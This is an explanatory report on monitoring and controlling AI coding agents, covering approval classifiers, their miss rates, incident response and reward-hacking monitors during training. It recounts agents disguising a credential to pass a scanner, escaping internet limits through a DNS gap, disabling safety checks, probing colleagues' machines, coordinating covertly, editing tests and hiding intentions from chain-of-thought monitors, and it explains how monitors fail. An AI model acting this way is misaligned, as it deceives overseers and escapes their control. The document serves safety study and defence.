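A monitor can judge an agent's action before the harness carries it out, later in the run, or after the run ends. A later judgement can draw on more evidence, but more of the harm may be irreversible by then. For example, a monitor that detects every mass deletion can't prevent one if it reads the record an hour afterwards.

| When the monitor judges | What it knows | Harm it can still prevent | Delay |
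|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The instructions, the steps so far and the proposed action, but not its result | Everything that action would do | The agent waits for each verdict |
| During the run | The results so far and the direction the run has taken | Later actions in the same run | None, unless the monitor pauses the run |
| After the run | The complete record, including the final report | Damage from work that nobody has used yet, and similar behaviour in other runs | None for the agent, though its user may have to wait for the result |

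Checking a finished run can still prevent harm if its output has not yet been used. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the OpenAI researcher Maja Trębacz points out that a developer can check an agent's output before it becomes part of a larger system. In the pricing run, a review after step 6 could still keep the altered tests out of the shop's software if the developer had not yet accepted the changes. A review after the run could not have helped with the contest entry on GitHub, because other participants had already read it.

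### A second agent at the sandbox boundary

By default, Codex may read files, edit a designated folder and run commands on the local machine without internet access. It has to ask the user before doing anything else. Until April 2026, users could answer each request or switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that constant requests make people less safe, because some users turn the limits off and others approve commands they don't understand. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had given standing approval to every command that begins with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

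Auto-review sends these requests to a separate Codex agent, which at launch ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, the reviewer reads a shortened transcript and the exact action that needs approval. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer weighs the likely damage against what the user asked for, so it may approve a risky action the user explicitly requested. When it refuses, it gives a reason, and the agent then finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. The run ends after repeated refusals.

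Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in approval requests to users with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agents took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, which required no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked its user. Under manual approval, users would have faced 720 requests instead of three.

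### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar check, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A classifier, which ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, reviews shell commands, web requests, changes on the machine outside the project and the launch of further agents. It doesn't review file reads, which change nothing, or edits to files inside the project, which the developer can inspect and reverse later. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

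Neither product would have checked the forbidden edit in the pricing run. Both files were in the project folder, so Codex would have treated step 5 as ordinary work inside the sandbox, and Claude Code would have allowed it without consulting the classifier. These checks are for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and an agent can break an explicit instruction without taking such an action.

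OpenAI and Anthropic chose to show the reviewer different things. Anthropic's reviewer, a classifier, doesn't see the agent's own text, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see tool results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included the agent's text and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen design is that if an agent cancels a computing job by name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or guessed it.

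### How often these checks fail

The published miss rates come from different tests and don't support a ranking of the two products.

| Check | Dangerous cases in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Whole runs from a hard monitoring benchmark | 3.9% |
| Auto mode | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
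| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |

Auto-review's best figure covers only injections meant to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share of injections missed rose to 9.8%, although they often agreed with the reviewer that the extra cases were not serious. The benchmark of whole runs is also easier to pass, because the reviewer succeeds if it rejects any one action in the run.

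False alarms are less frequent. Auto-review refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal traffic. Its quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. But the second stage also allows some actions that the first stage rightly blocked, which raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

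With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The test also includes only cases that somebody noticed, because an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so it may leave out subtler overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

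Results from harder tests vary widely. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test, in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). The classifier reviewed only 91 of the 142 and missed 64 of those. The other 51 were types of action that Claude Code allows without review, so a better classifier could not have stopped them.

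Human reviewers may catch even fewer dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a human check after auto mode would have left 110 misses. The testers were not protecting their own systems, and employees with something to lose might be more careful. But the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and employees would probably tire too.

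Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, an agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The same announcement also reports a prompt-injection test whose results reflect the models more than the checks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the test, which made 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any approval check, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against Sol. Auto-review therefore cut the success rate against Sol by about two thirds, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

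The strongest argument for checking actions before they run is that a single command can do a great deal of damage. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped the commands. An alarm raised even one minute later would probably have come too late.

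### The long-running model of July 2026

Checking actions one at a time can miss a problem even when every individual judgment is correct. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $100 without approval, and it places 40 orders of $90. Each order is within the limit, but the agent has spent $3,600 that nobody approved. To catch this, a reviewer has to add up the orders or work out what the agent is using them for.

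OpenAI encountered this problem with a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about distances between points in a plane. It was also the model that published the contest entry on GitHub, and it misbehaved in other ways during limited, monitored use inside the company. When a security scanner blocked its attempt to use a credential, for example, it disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. The model stated its purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so anyone who read the whole run could have seen what it was doing.

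OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. An agent may respect a limit on the first day and overlook it on the third without deciding to break it. A check that covers only the latest action and a few recent messages may not include the instruction either.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of such incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done in a session. It also built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can resume the session if the alarm was false.

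If the user makes that decision, a false alarm does little harm, so the monitor can be more sensitive. But the user wants the work finished, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people who see many warnings start approving the flagged actions without much scrutiny. This approach is also of little use in training or large evaluations, where usually no user is watching the agent.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model started another coding session with its safety checks disabled, although the task didn't require that. In another, it explored its user's machines and tried to enter some belonging to other employees, without good reason. In a third, it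 tried to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

The replay is encouraging but weak evidence for the new safeguards. OpenAI gives no counts, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 30% to 60% or from 50% to 95%. The model did not always repeat its misbehaviour, and OpenAI could not rebuild the original environments exactly, so a run may have gone well in the replay for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. OpenAI also already knew about these situations when it designed the safeguards. The third miss was harmless only by luck, since the same decision on a machine that responded faster could have interrupted other work.

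OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That statement covers monitored internal use of this model, not the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, which took place during an evaluation without such a monitor.

### Shortening records that are too long to read

When a run lasts for days, its record has to be shortened before a monitor can judge the whole of it. In 2025 Anthropic described using hierarchical summarization to monitor computer use, in which Claude operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Reviewers use the combined summaries to decide what to examine more closely. These summaries can reveal harm that is visible only across many requests. For example, hundreds of requests from one account to post product reviews suggest a trade in fake reviews, even though each request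 is ordinary on its own.

Suppose a model divides a run of 2 million tokens into 40 segments and summarises each one in 500 tokens. The final reader then receives 20,000 tokens, 1% of the original. Computation falls by much less, because the summarising model still has to read all 2 million. If each summary keeps an important detail 90% of the time, and the evidence of a plan is spread over four segments, the summaries keep all four details only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

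A summary can also be accurate but leave out a violation. "Updated two expected prices and reran the tests" accurately describes step 5 in the pricing run, but doesn't show that the user had prohibited the edit. The summarising model needs the user's prohibitions in its input to recognise that the edit matters. Auto-review's shortened transcript carries a similar risk, and its reviewer has to decide while the agent waits. Someone investigating the run afterwards can check the original record if the developer has kept it.

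### Judging several agents together

Some harm can't be seen in any single run, however closely a monitor reads it. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had known of the episode and had not disclosed it publicly. A monitor reading one of those runs might have seen only an agent saving a note on an obscure website, which would not have seemed urgent. Counting how often agents wrote to each outside site, across all runs, would have put DSEwiki near the top of the list.

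The message board in July also changed what agents worked on. OpenAI found that some dropped their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group, while a few took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. A monitor that couldn't see the other agents' messages would struggle to explain either change.

Delegation between agents needs its own checks even when it is allowed. The helper agent treats the delegating agent as its user, so any task it receives looks authorised, even if the original user never asked for it. Anthropic's auto mode therefore uses a classifier to check the assignment before the helper starts, while the original user's request is still visible. The classifier also reviews everything the helper did before the results are returned, in case something the helper read had hijacked it. The classifier can refuse an assignment, but if it finds a problem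 in the final review, it only attaches a warning to the results.

### After an alert

An alert's severity is separate from its urgency. OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4 rates how seriously a model has misbehaved, while an alert's priority determines who hears about it and how soon. An agent that lies about its test results may have behaved badly without creating an emergency, but one that leaves its sandbox by mistake may need to be stopped at once. The arrangements OpenAI described in August 2026 concentrate on urgent cases like the second.

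| What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|
| The monitor has found concerning activity | It notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes |
| The activity probably violates a critical security boundary | It pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night, and they may end the experiment |
| The teams can't show within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false | They are expected to pause the activity |
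| Nobody answers the page | Software to end the evaluation automatically was still in development |

The rule on pausing puts the burden of proof on those who want the run to continue. The evidence is often unclear at the start, and a team that had to prove a violation before pausing might debate for hours while the agent kept working.

When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still defining which behaviour belongs at which level. The draft triggers included trying to bypass a boundary, coordinating between runs without authorisation, and circumventing another company's security controls. OpenAI also planned to specify who may isolate systems, who notifies affected companies and who approves a restart. A separate tool would let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or test type, without tracking down every run by hand.

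Both 30-minute periods begin after the monitor has noticed something. If detection takes 15 minutes and the teams use all the time they have, an agent can act for 75 minutes after its first violation. At one tool call every ten seconds, it could make 450 calls. During the July attack, one agent gave another six minutes to carry out an intrusion, so the exchange could have ended long before anybody had to answer a page.

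The attack as a whole moved more slowly. After regaining internet access, the agents took about 16 hours to start a new message board and 77 hours to obtain secrets from Hugging Face. A response within 75 minutes would have interrupted the attack near its beginning, but it could not have prevented any single step that took seconds. Developers have to rely on blocks, approval checks and restricted access for those steps.

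OpenAI says that its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. The main drawback is false alarms. If a training run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a false alarm that halts it for two hours wastes $60,000. A developer could accept that loss for a suspected escape to the internet, but not for every doubtful claim in an agent's final report. Automatic shutdown therefore suits violations that a machine can identify with little interpretation, such as a network connection from an environment that should have none.

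### The incident of 20 September 2026

A month after OpenAI announced its rules, an agent in one of its training runs bypassed its internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent had to find information about the author of a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried and failed to reach other search engines through code. It then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information, and searched the benchmark's data for the answer. Next it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the attempt. Finally, it reached a chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses.

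The early steps would have been hard to fault individually. Trying another search engine is a sensible response to a bad one, and the benchmark's data were in the offline copy the agent was allowed to use. Together, the steps show the agent moving away from its task and closer to breaking its restrictions. A monitor following the whole run had three warnings before the breach: the failed searches outside the permitted tool, the search for the answers and the blocked attempt to contact a chatbot.

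Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, which was very fast compared with July but may still have been too slow to stop any of the messages. The agent sent a trial question about the capital of France, then 18 more messages. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked about ways to gain wider access. Its script waited up to 19 seconds for each answer, so it could have sent all 18 in under six minutes.

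The response was much weaker than the detection. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether it was supposed to. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. The August rule probably applied, since OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. If so, the run lasted roughly five times as long as the rule allowed. In July, agents were still extending their access four and a half hours after the decisive alert, so OpenAI had cut the time to detect a breach far more than the time to stop one.

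Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) says the shutdown system should have ended the run but failed. The failure may also have given false reassurance, because people who expect software to stop a dangerous run can assume the danger has passed if the run is still going. A developer can check for this fault in advance by occasionally staging a harmless breach and measuring how long the run continues.

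OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model, even though the training already penalised what the model had done. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

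OpenAI tested its own defences during the pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments and a large campaign in which OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out. The agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they used. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a capable agent could do so with effort. OpenAI also improved its shutdown systems before the restart, but The Tribune gives no figure for how quickly they now stop a run.

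On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By November, OpenAI listed blocking safeguards as a separate layer from monitoring, which fits what happened in September, when the alert worked but the agent kept running.

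## Monitoring during training

In reinforcement learning, misbehaviour that a monitor misses also changes the model. If an agent edits a test against its instructions and no monitor notices, the grader rewards the run, and the training software makes similar behaviour more likely in later runs. In deployment, the same missed edit leaves the customer with a bad test file but doesn't change the model.

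In one common training method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. Suppose a model attempts the pricing repair ten times. The tests contradict each other, so no honest repair can pass them all. In nine attempts the model stops and reports the conflict, which scores 0, and in one it edits the test file, which scores 1. The average is 0.1. Training then makes the model more likely to edit the test file, which scored 0.9 above the average, and slightly less likely to report the conflict, which scored 0.1 below it, even though the developer wanted the honest reports.

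A rare behaviour can quickly become common this way. If a model cheats on one attempt in 1,000 at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5, it cheats on under 1% of attempts after five rounds, about 5% after ten and about half after 17. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a monitor is most useful while the behaviour is still rare.

One advantage of training over deployment is that developers save versions of a model as it learns, called checkpoints, and can go back to one from before an unwanted behaviour spread. To do so, they need to know when the behaviour began, and going back does not retrieve anything an agent has already sent outside the training environment.

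### How far a learned habit reaches

Anthropic has published two results that differ on whether a model that learns to cheat in training also misbehaves elsewhere. Its *From shortcuts to sabotage*, which arngrimr quotes in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, reports that misalignment rose sharply on every evaluation when a model learned to reward hack, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in the ways those evaluations measured.

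Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated often, including in a replica of the conditions that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. But it would do such things when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was plainly visible.

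The narrower result is only partly reassuring, because a developer could test Hacker Opus in ordinary conversations and find nothing wrong. Coding agents regularly work with tests and automatic checks, which may resemble graders enough to bring the habit back. Monitoring during training might catch the habit as it forms, before anyone has to guess which situations will trigger it.

### What OpenAI found in its training records

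After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from the training of the research model that had done most of the damage. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the model. In one of those runs, agents also became more likely to probe the computer systems around them for weaknesses, particularly when a tool or internet access they expected was missing or broken.

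One task required an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had more privileges than it should have, and used them to gain full control of the machine. It then changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task in a very large run has an intended solution.

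Unauthorised communication, by contrast, became more serious but not more common. OpenAI found that agents often began by leaving notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not the only agents there. Training then reinforced the improvised collaboration, which probably made agents more likely to think of the July message board.

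A monitor that only counted incidents would have missed this change. Suppose that 1,000 runs in every million contain unauthorised messages throughout training, but the number of those runs that share forbidden data rises from 10 to 200. The total stays flat while the dangerous cases increase twentyfold. A developer therefore has to track severity separately and base alerts on it.

Like the replay of the July attack, the review relied on detectors that OpenAI had improved with hindsight. This affects the trends less than the absolute rates, because the review applied the same detector to early and late records. But a detector tuned on the July agents may catch later forms of a behaviour better than earlier ones, which would exaggerate the rise. If the model's reasoning became less candid during training, the review would instead understate it.

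The review also can't prove that the rewards caused the rise. The model was becoming more capable, so it may have found holes that an earlier version had looked for and missed. The charts for probing and communication each cover a single run that contributed to a model already known to have misbehaved, with no comparison run. A proper test would be to resume training from an early checkpoint without the impossible tasks and see whether probing still increased. Reward is still a likely cause, because OpenAI found cases in which probing earned it.

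Researchers have begun to measure such causes more directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If the method works on the largest runs, a developer could find out whether its tasks, its graders or something else is making a behaviour more common, instead of having to infer the cause from a rising trend.

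### Four uses of a flag

When a monitor flags a training run, the developer can stop training, repair the task, drop the flagged attempt from the training data or penalise the model for it. These responses affect the model's later behaviour differently.

| Response | Effect on the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the training | It learns nothing more until someone restarts it | A false alarm wastes expensive computing time |
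| Repair the task | Cheating on that task no longer pays | The same fault may remain in other tasks |
| Drop the attempt | It learns nothing from that attempt | Attempts that the monitor missed still earn rewards |
| Penalise the model | The flagged behaviour becomes less likely | The model may learn to avoid the flag instead |

Repairing the task stops even cheating that no monitor has seen. If the pricing task's tests agree with each other and are protected from edits, the agent can't earn reward by changing them, whatever it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But each repair takes work, and the developer has to find the fault first.

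Dropping flagged attempts is less effective than it looks because the cheating attempts that the monitor missed stay in the data, and all of them earned full marks. Training therefore still favours cheating, though from fewer examples of it.

A penalty can remove the incentive even when the monitor is far from perfect. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s* and then earns 1, while cheating always satisfies the grader. The monitor has recall *R*. A cheating attempt earns 1 if the monitor misses it and loses *c* if the monitor catches it. Cheating then earns more than honest work on average whenever

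*R* < (1 − *s*) / (1 + *c*)

On a hard task that the model solves honestly 5% of the time, a developer that withholds the reward for detected cheating but adds no penalty (*c* = 0) needs a recall of at least 95% to remove the incentive to cheat. With a penalty of 1, it needs about 48%. On an impossible task (*s* = 0), withholding the reward removes the incentive only if the monitor catches all cheating, while a penalty of 1 removes it once recall exceeds 50%.

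The formula assumes that all cheating is equally easy to spot. Suppose 99% of cheating is obvious, and the monitor catches 95% of it, while 1% is subtle, and the monitor catches only 5% of that. Overall recall starts at about 94%. With a penalty of 1, an obvious cheat loses 0.9 on average while a subtle cheat gains 0.9, so training suppresses obvious cheating and strengthens subtle cheating. If only subtle cheating survives, recall falls to 5% even though the monitor hasn't changed. The number of flags may also fall for a while, which can look like success.

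### Why a penalty on reasoning is risky

Models often write in their reasoning that they are about to cheat, which makes that reasoning valuable to a monitor. This is the starting point of the case against penalising flagged reasoning, although it also makes the penalty tempting.

A model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing down its intention. The second option also earns the reward for cheating, so it will often score higher if the model can still cheat without reasoning about it openly.

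The developer will then struggle to tell whether the model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it, because the developer relies on the monitor's flags to measure cheating and both outcomes reduce them. If all this holds, a penalty on reasoning can leave the cheating in place and remove the developer's best means of finding it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this argument on a reasoning model comparable to o3-mini as it trained on coding tasks graded by automatic tests. The model discovered two general tricks for earning full marks without solving the task, both of which prevented the tests from running properly. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored the runs. It caught 95% of the runs that used these tricks when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could read only the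 actions. In training, any cheating the monitor misses can be rewarded.

Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict on the agents' reasoning to the reward. With light training pressure, the agents cheated less and did better work. With more pressure, they still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intention in the chain of thought, so the monitor stopped detecting the cheating. The paper recommends that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if agents perform or behave somewhat worse as a result. It calls this loss a "monitorability tax".

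The experiment used one family of models, and the tricks took only a line or two of code, so an agent hardly needs to reason aloud to repeat them. A long attack on an unfamiliar system requires planning, which may be much harder to keep out of the agent's written reasoning.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When the harmful part of a task was so difficult that a model had to work it out in writing, the model exposed its plan to the monitor. It could learn to hide its intentions only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor. This result supports using monitors that only observe, but it does little to justify penalising flagged reasoning, because such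 penalties optimise the model against the monitor.

OpenAI then ran a version of the experiment by accident. In 2026 it discovered that, despite its policy against grading chains of thought, graders had seen them in some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, affecting 8% of training episodes.

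These accidents suggest that letting graders see a model's reasoning to a limited extent does not immediately ruin it as evidence, but they don't show that deliberate penalties are safe. A grader that happens to see the reasoning while scoring an answer probably exerts much less pressure on it than one that looks for bad intentions and punishes them. The accidents also show that a written policy is not enough, since OpenAI learned of the exposure only after building an automated system to look for it.

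The same problem can affect monitors that don't depend on the chain of thought. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained against an AI judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to detect, or tricked it by impersonating it. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore detect almost no cheating later.

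Hu and colleagues propose a fifth use for a flag. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from flagged attempts but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), which the developer removes after training. In the experiments, removing them prevented reward hacks that the monitor had caught and some that it could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. A plausible explanation is that obvious and subtle cheating rely on some of the same learned behaviour, so much of both ends up in the removable parameters. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors, and the method may not separate cheating from other behaviour as well in a large model.

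### The case for alignment reward models

A developer that only observes training may see a model learn to cheat without preventing it. Stopping every run in which a monitor flags cheating would make training impossible because cheating is common, and people can't fix millions of tasks at once. Developers therefore have a strong reason to include good conduct in the training reward.

An alignment reward model does this. It judges whether the agent behaved as it should, and the training software combines its score with the task score. In the pricing run, the tests would give full marks for the edit to the test file, but the alignment reward model would take marks away. It could also reward an agent that stopped and reported the conflict, which a cheating penalty alone would not do.

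OpenAI is extending these models to more of its training. Its August plan included improving their coverage and consistency across tasks and stages, training models to be honest about their actions and failures, and reducing behaviour that exploits graders, tools or oversight. OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather that evidence.

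The results so far are mixed. Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol in ordinary coding work, but penalties did not stop a model in training from reaching a public chatbot in September. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it more often went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI hoped to keep the base model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

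GPT-6.1 Astra may have received only part of the new training, so its failure is weak evidence about alignment reward models in general. It still shows that a new model can do worse than its predecessor on the behaviour its developer is trying to improve. The tests caught this regression, but they would have missed it if the model had learned to behave well only when tested.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

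Developers can use penalties and still keep the agent's reasoning readable by showing graders and monitors different evidence. Graders and alignment reward models see only the agent's actions and final answer, while the monitor also sees the reasoning but does not affect the score. The training guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

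A grader is weaker without access to the agent's reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a monitor without it missed eight times as much cheating as one with it. By the formula above, 60% recall would still be enough to remove the incentive to cheat with a penalty of 1, but the incentive would remain in subtle cases. Actions are at least harder to conceal than thoughts. For example, if an agent cheats by changing a test file, a log outside its control will record the change.

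*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the graders see only the output. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking answers may carry the same style into its reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning may also make an innocent-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both. The paper found ways to reduce these effects, but developers should not assume that hiding the reasoning from graders eliminates them.

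Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning when they choose which version to keep, even if no grader reads that reasoning. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that the chain-of-thought monitor flags least. That version may be the best behaved, or it may be the least candid in its reasoning. Choosing among ten versions exerts far less pressure than millions of individual rewards, but the effect accumulates if the team does it at every stage.

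Flags based on an agent's reasoning are therefore most useful for finding and repairing flawed tasks. If an agent writes that the tests contradict each other and that it will edit them, the developer can fix the tests for every later attempt. This also removes the reward for agents that would have made the same edit without mentioning it.

### What a run would need before it continues

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack describes planned severity thresholds for responding to misalignment during reinforcement learning. The most serious behaviour would require immediate containment, less serious behaviour a correction during the run, and the least serious a correction before the next run. A developer has to choose such thresholds before the run begins. Otherwise, once a behaviour is flagged, people who want the run to finish will decide whether it is serious enough to stop the run.

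OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about the risks of an activity, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

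The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, not the later use of a model by employees or customers. Many of them correspond to failures described earlier:

| Recommendation | Failure that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Check training tasks with agents and by hand | Impossible tasks that reward probing |
| Adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment | Rewards for cheating |
| Track how often models recognise tests, and block a run above a set level | Good behaviour that occurs only in tests |
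| Have models from the run attack their own sandbox and every service they can reach | Shared services that offer a way out |
| Store transcripts where nobody can alter them | Agents that try to rewrite their logs |
| Monitor live with high recall, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically | Slow discovery and slow shutdown |

The limit on test recognition needs particular care, because training a model not to mention tests would lower the measured rate even if the model still recognised them. Like other evidence from the chain of thought, the measure is informative only if training does not target it.

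Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The performance reviews of managers responsible for a run would also take into account its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a personal reason to fix problems early, though it could also tempt them to play down incidents.

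If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without these records, a company could shut a model down and still pass its misaligned behavior on to the next one.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. During training, OpenAI keeps frontier models offline and measures their monitorability. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

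OpenAI also built a system called Control Room, which stops further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It runs in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. If Control Room works as described, stopping a run may now take less time than detecting a breach.

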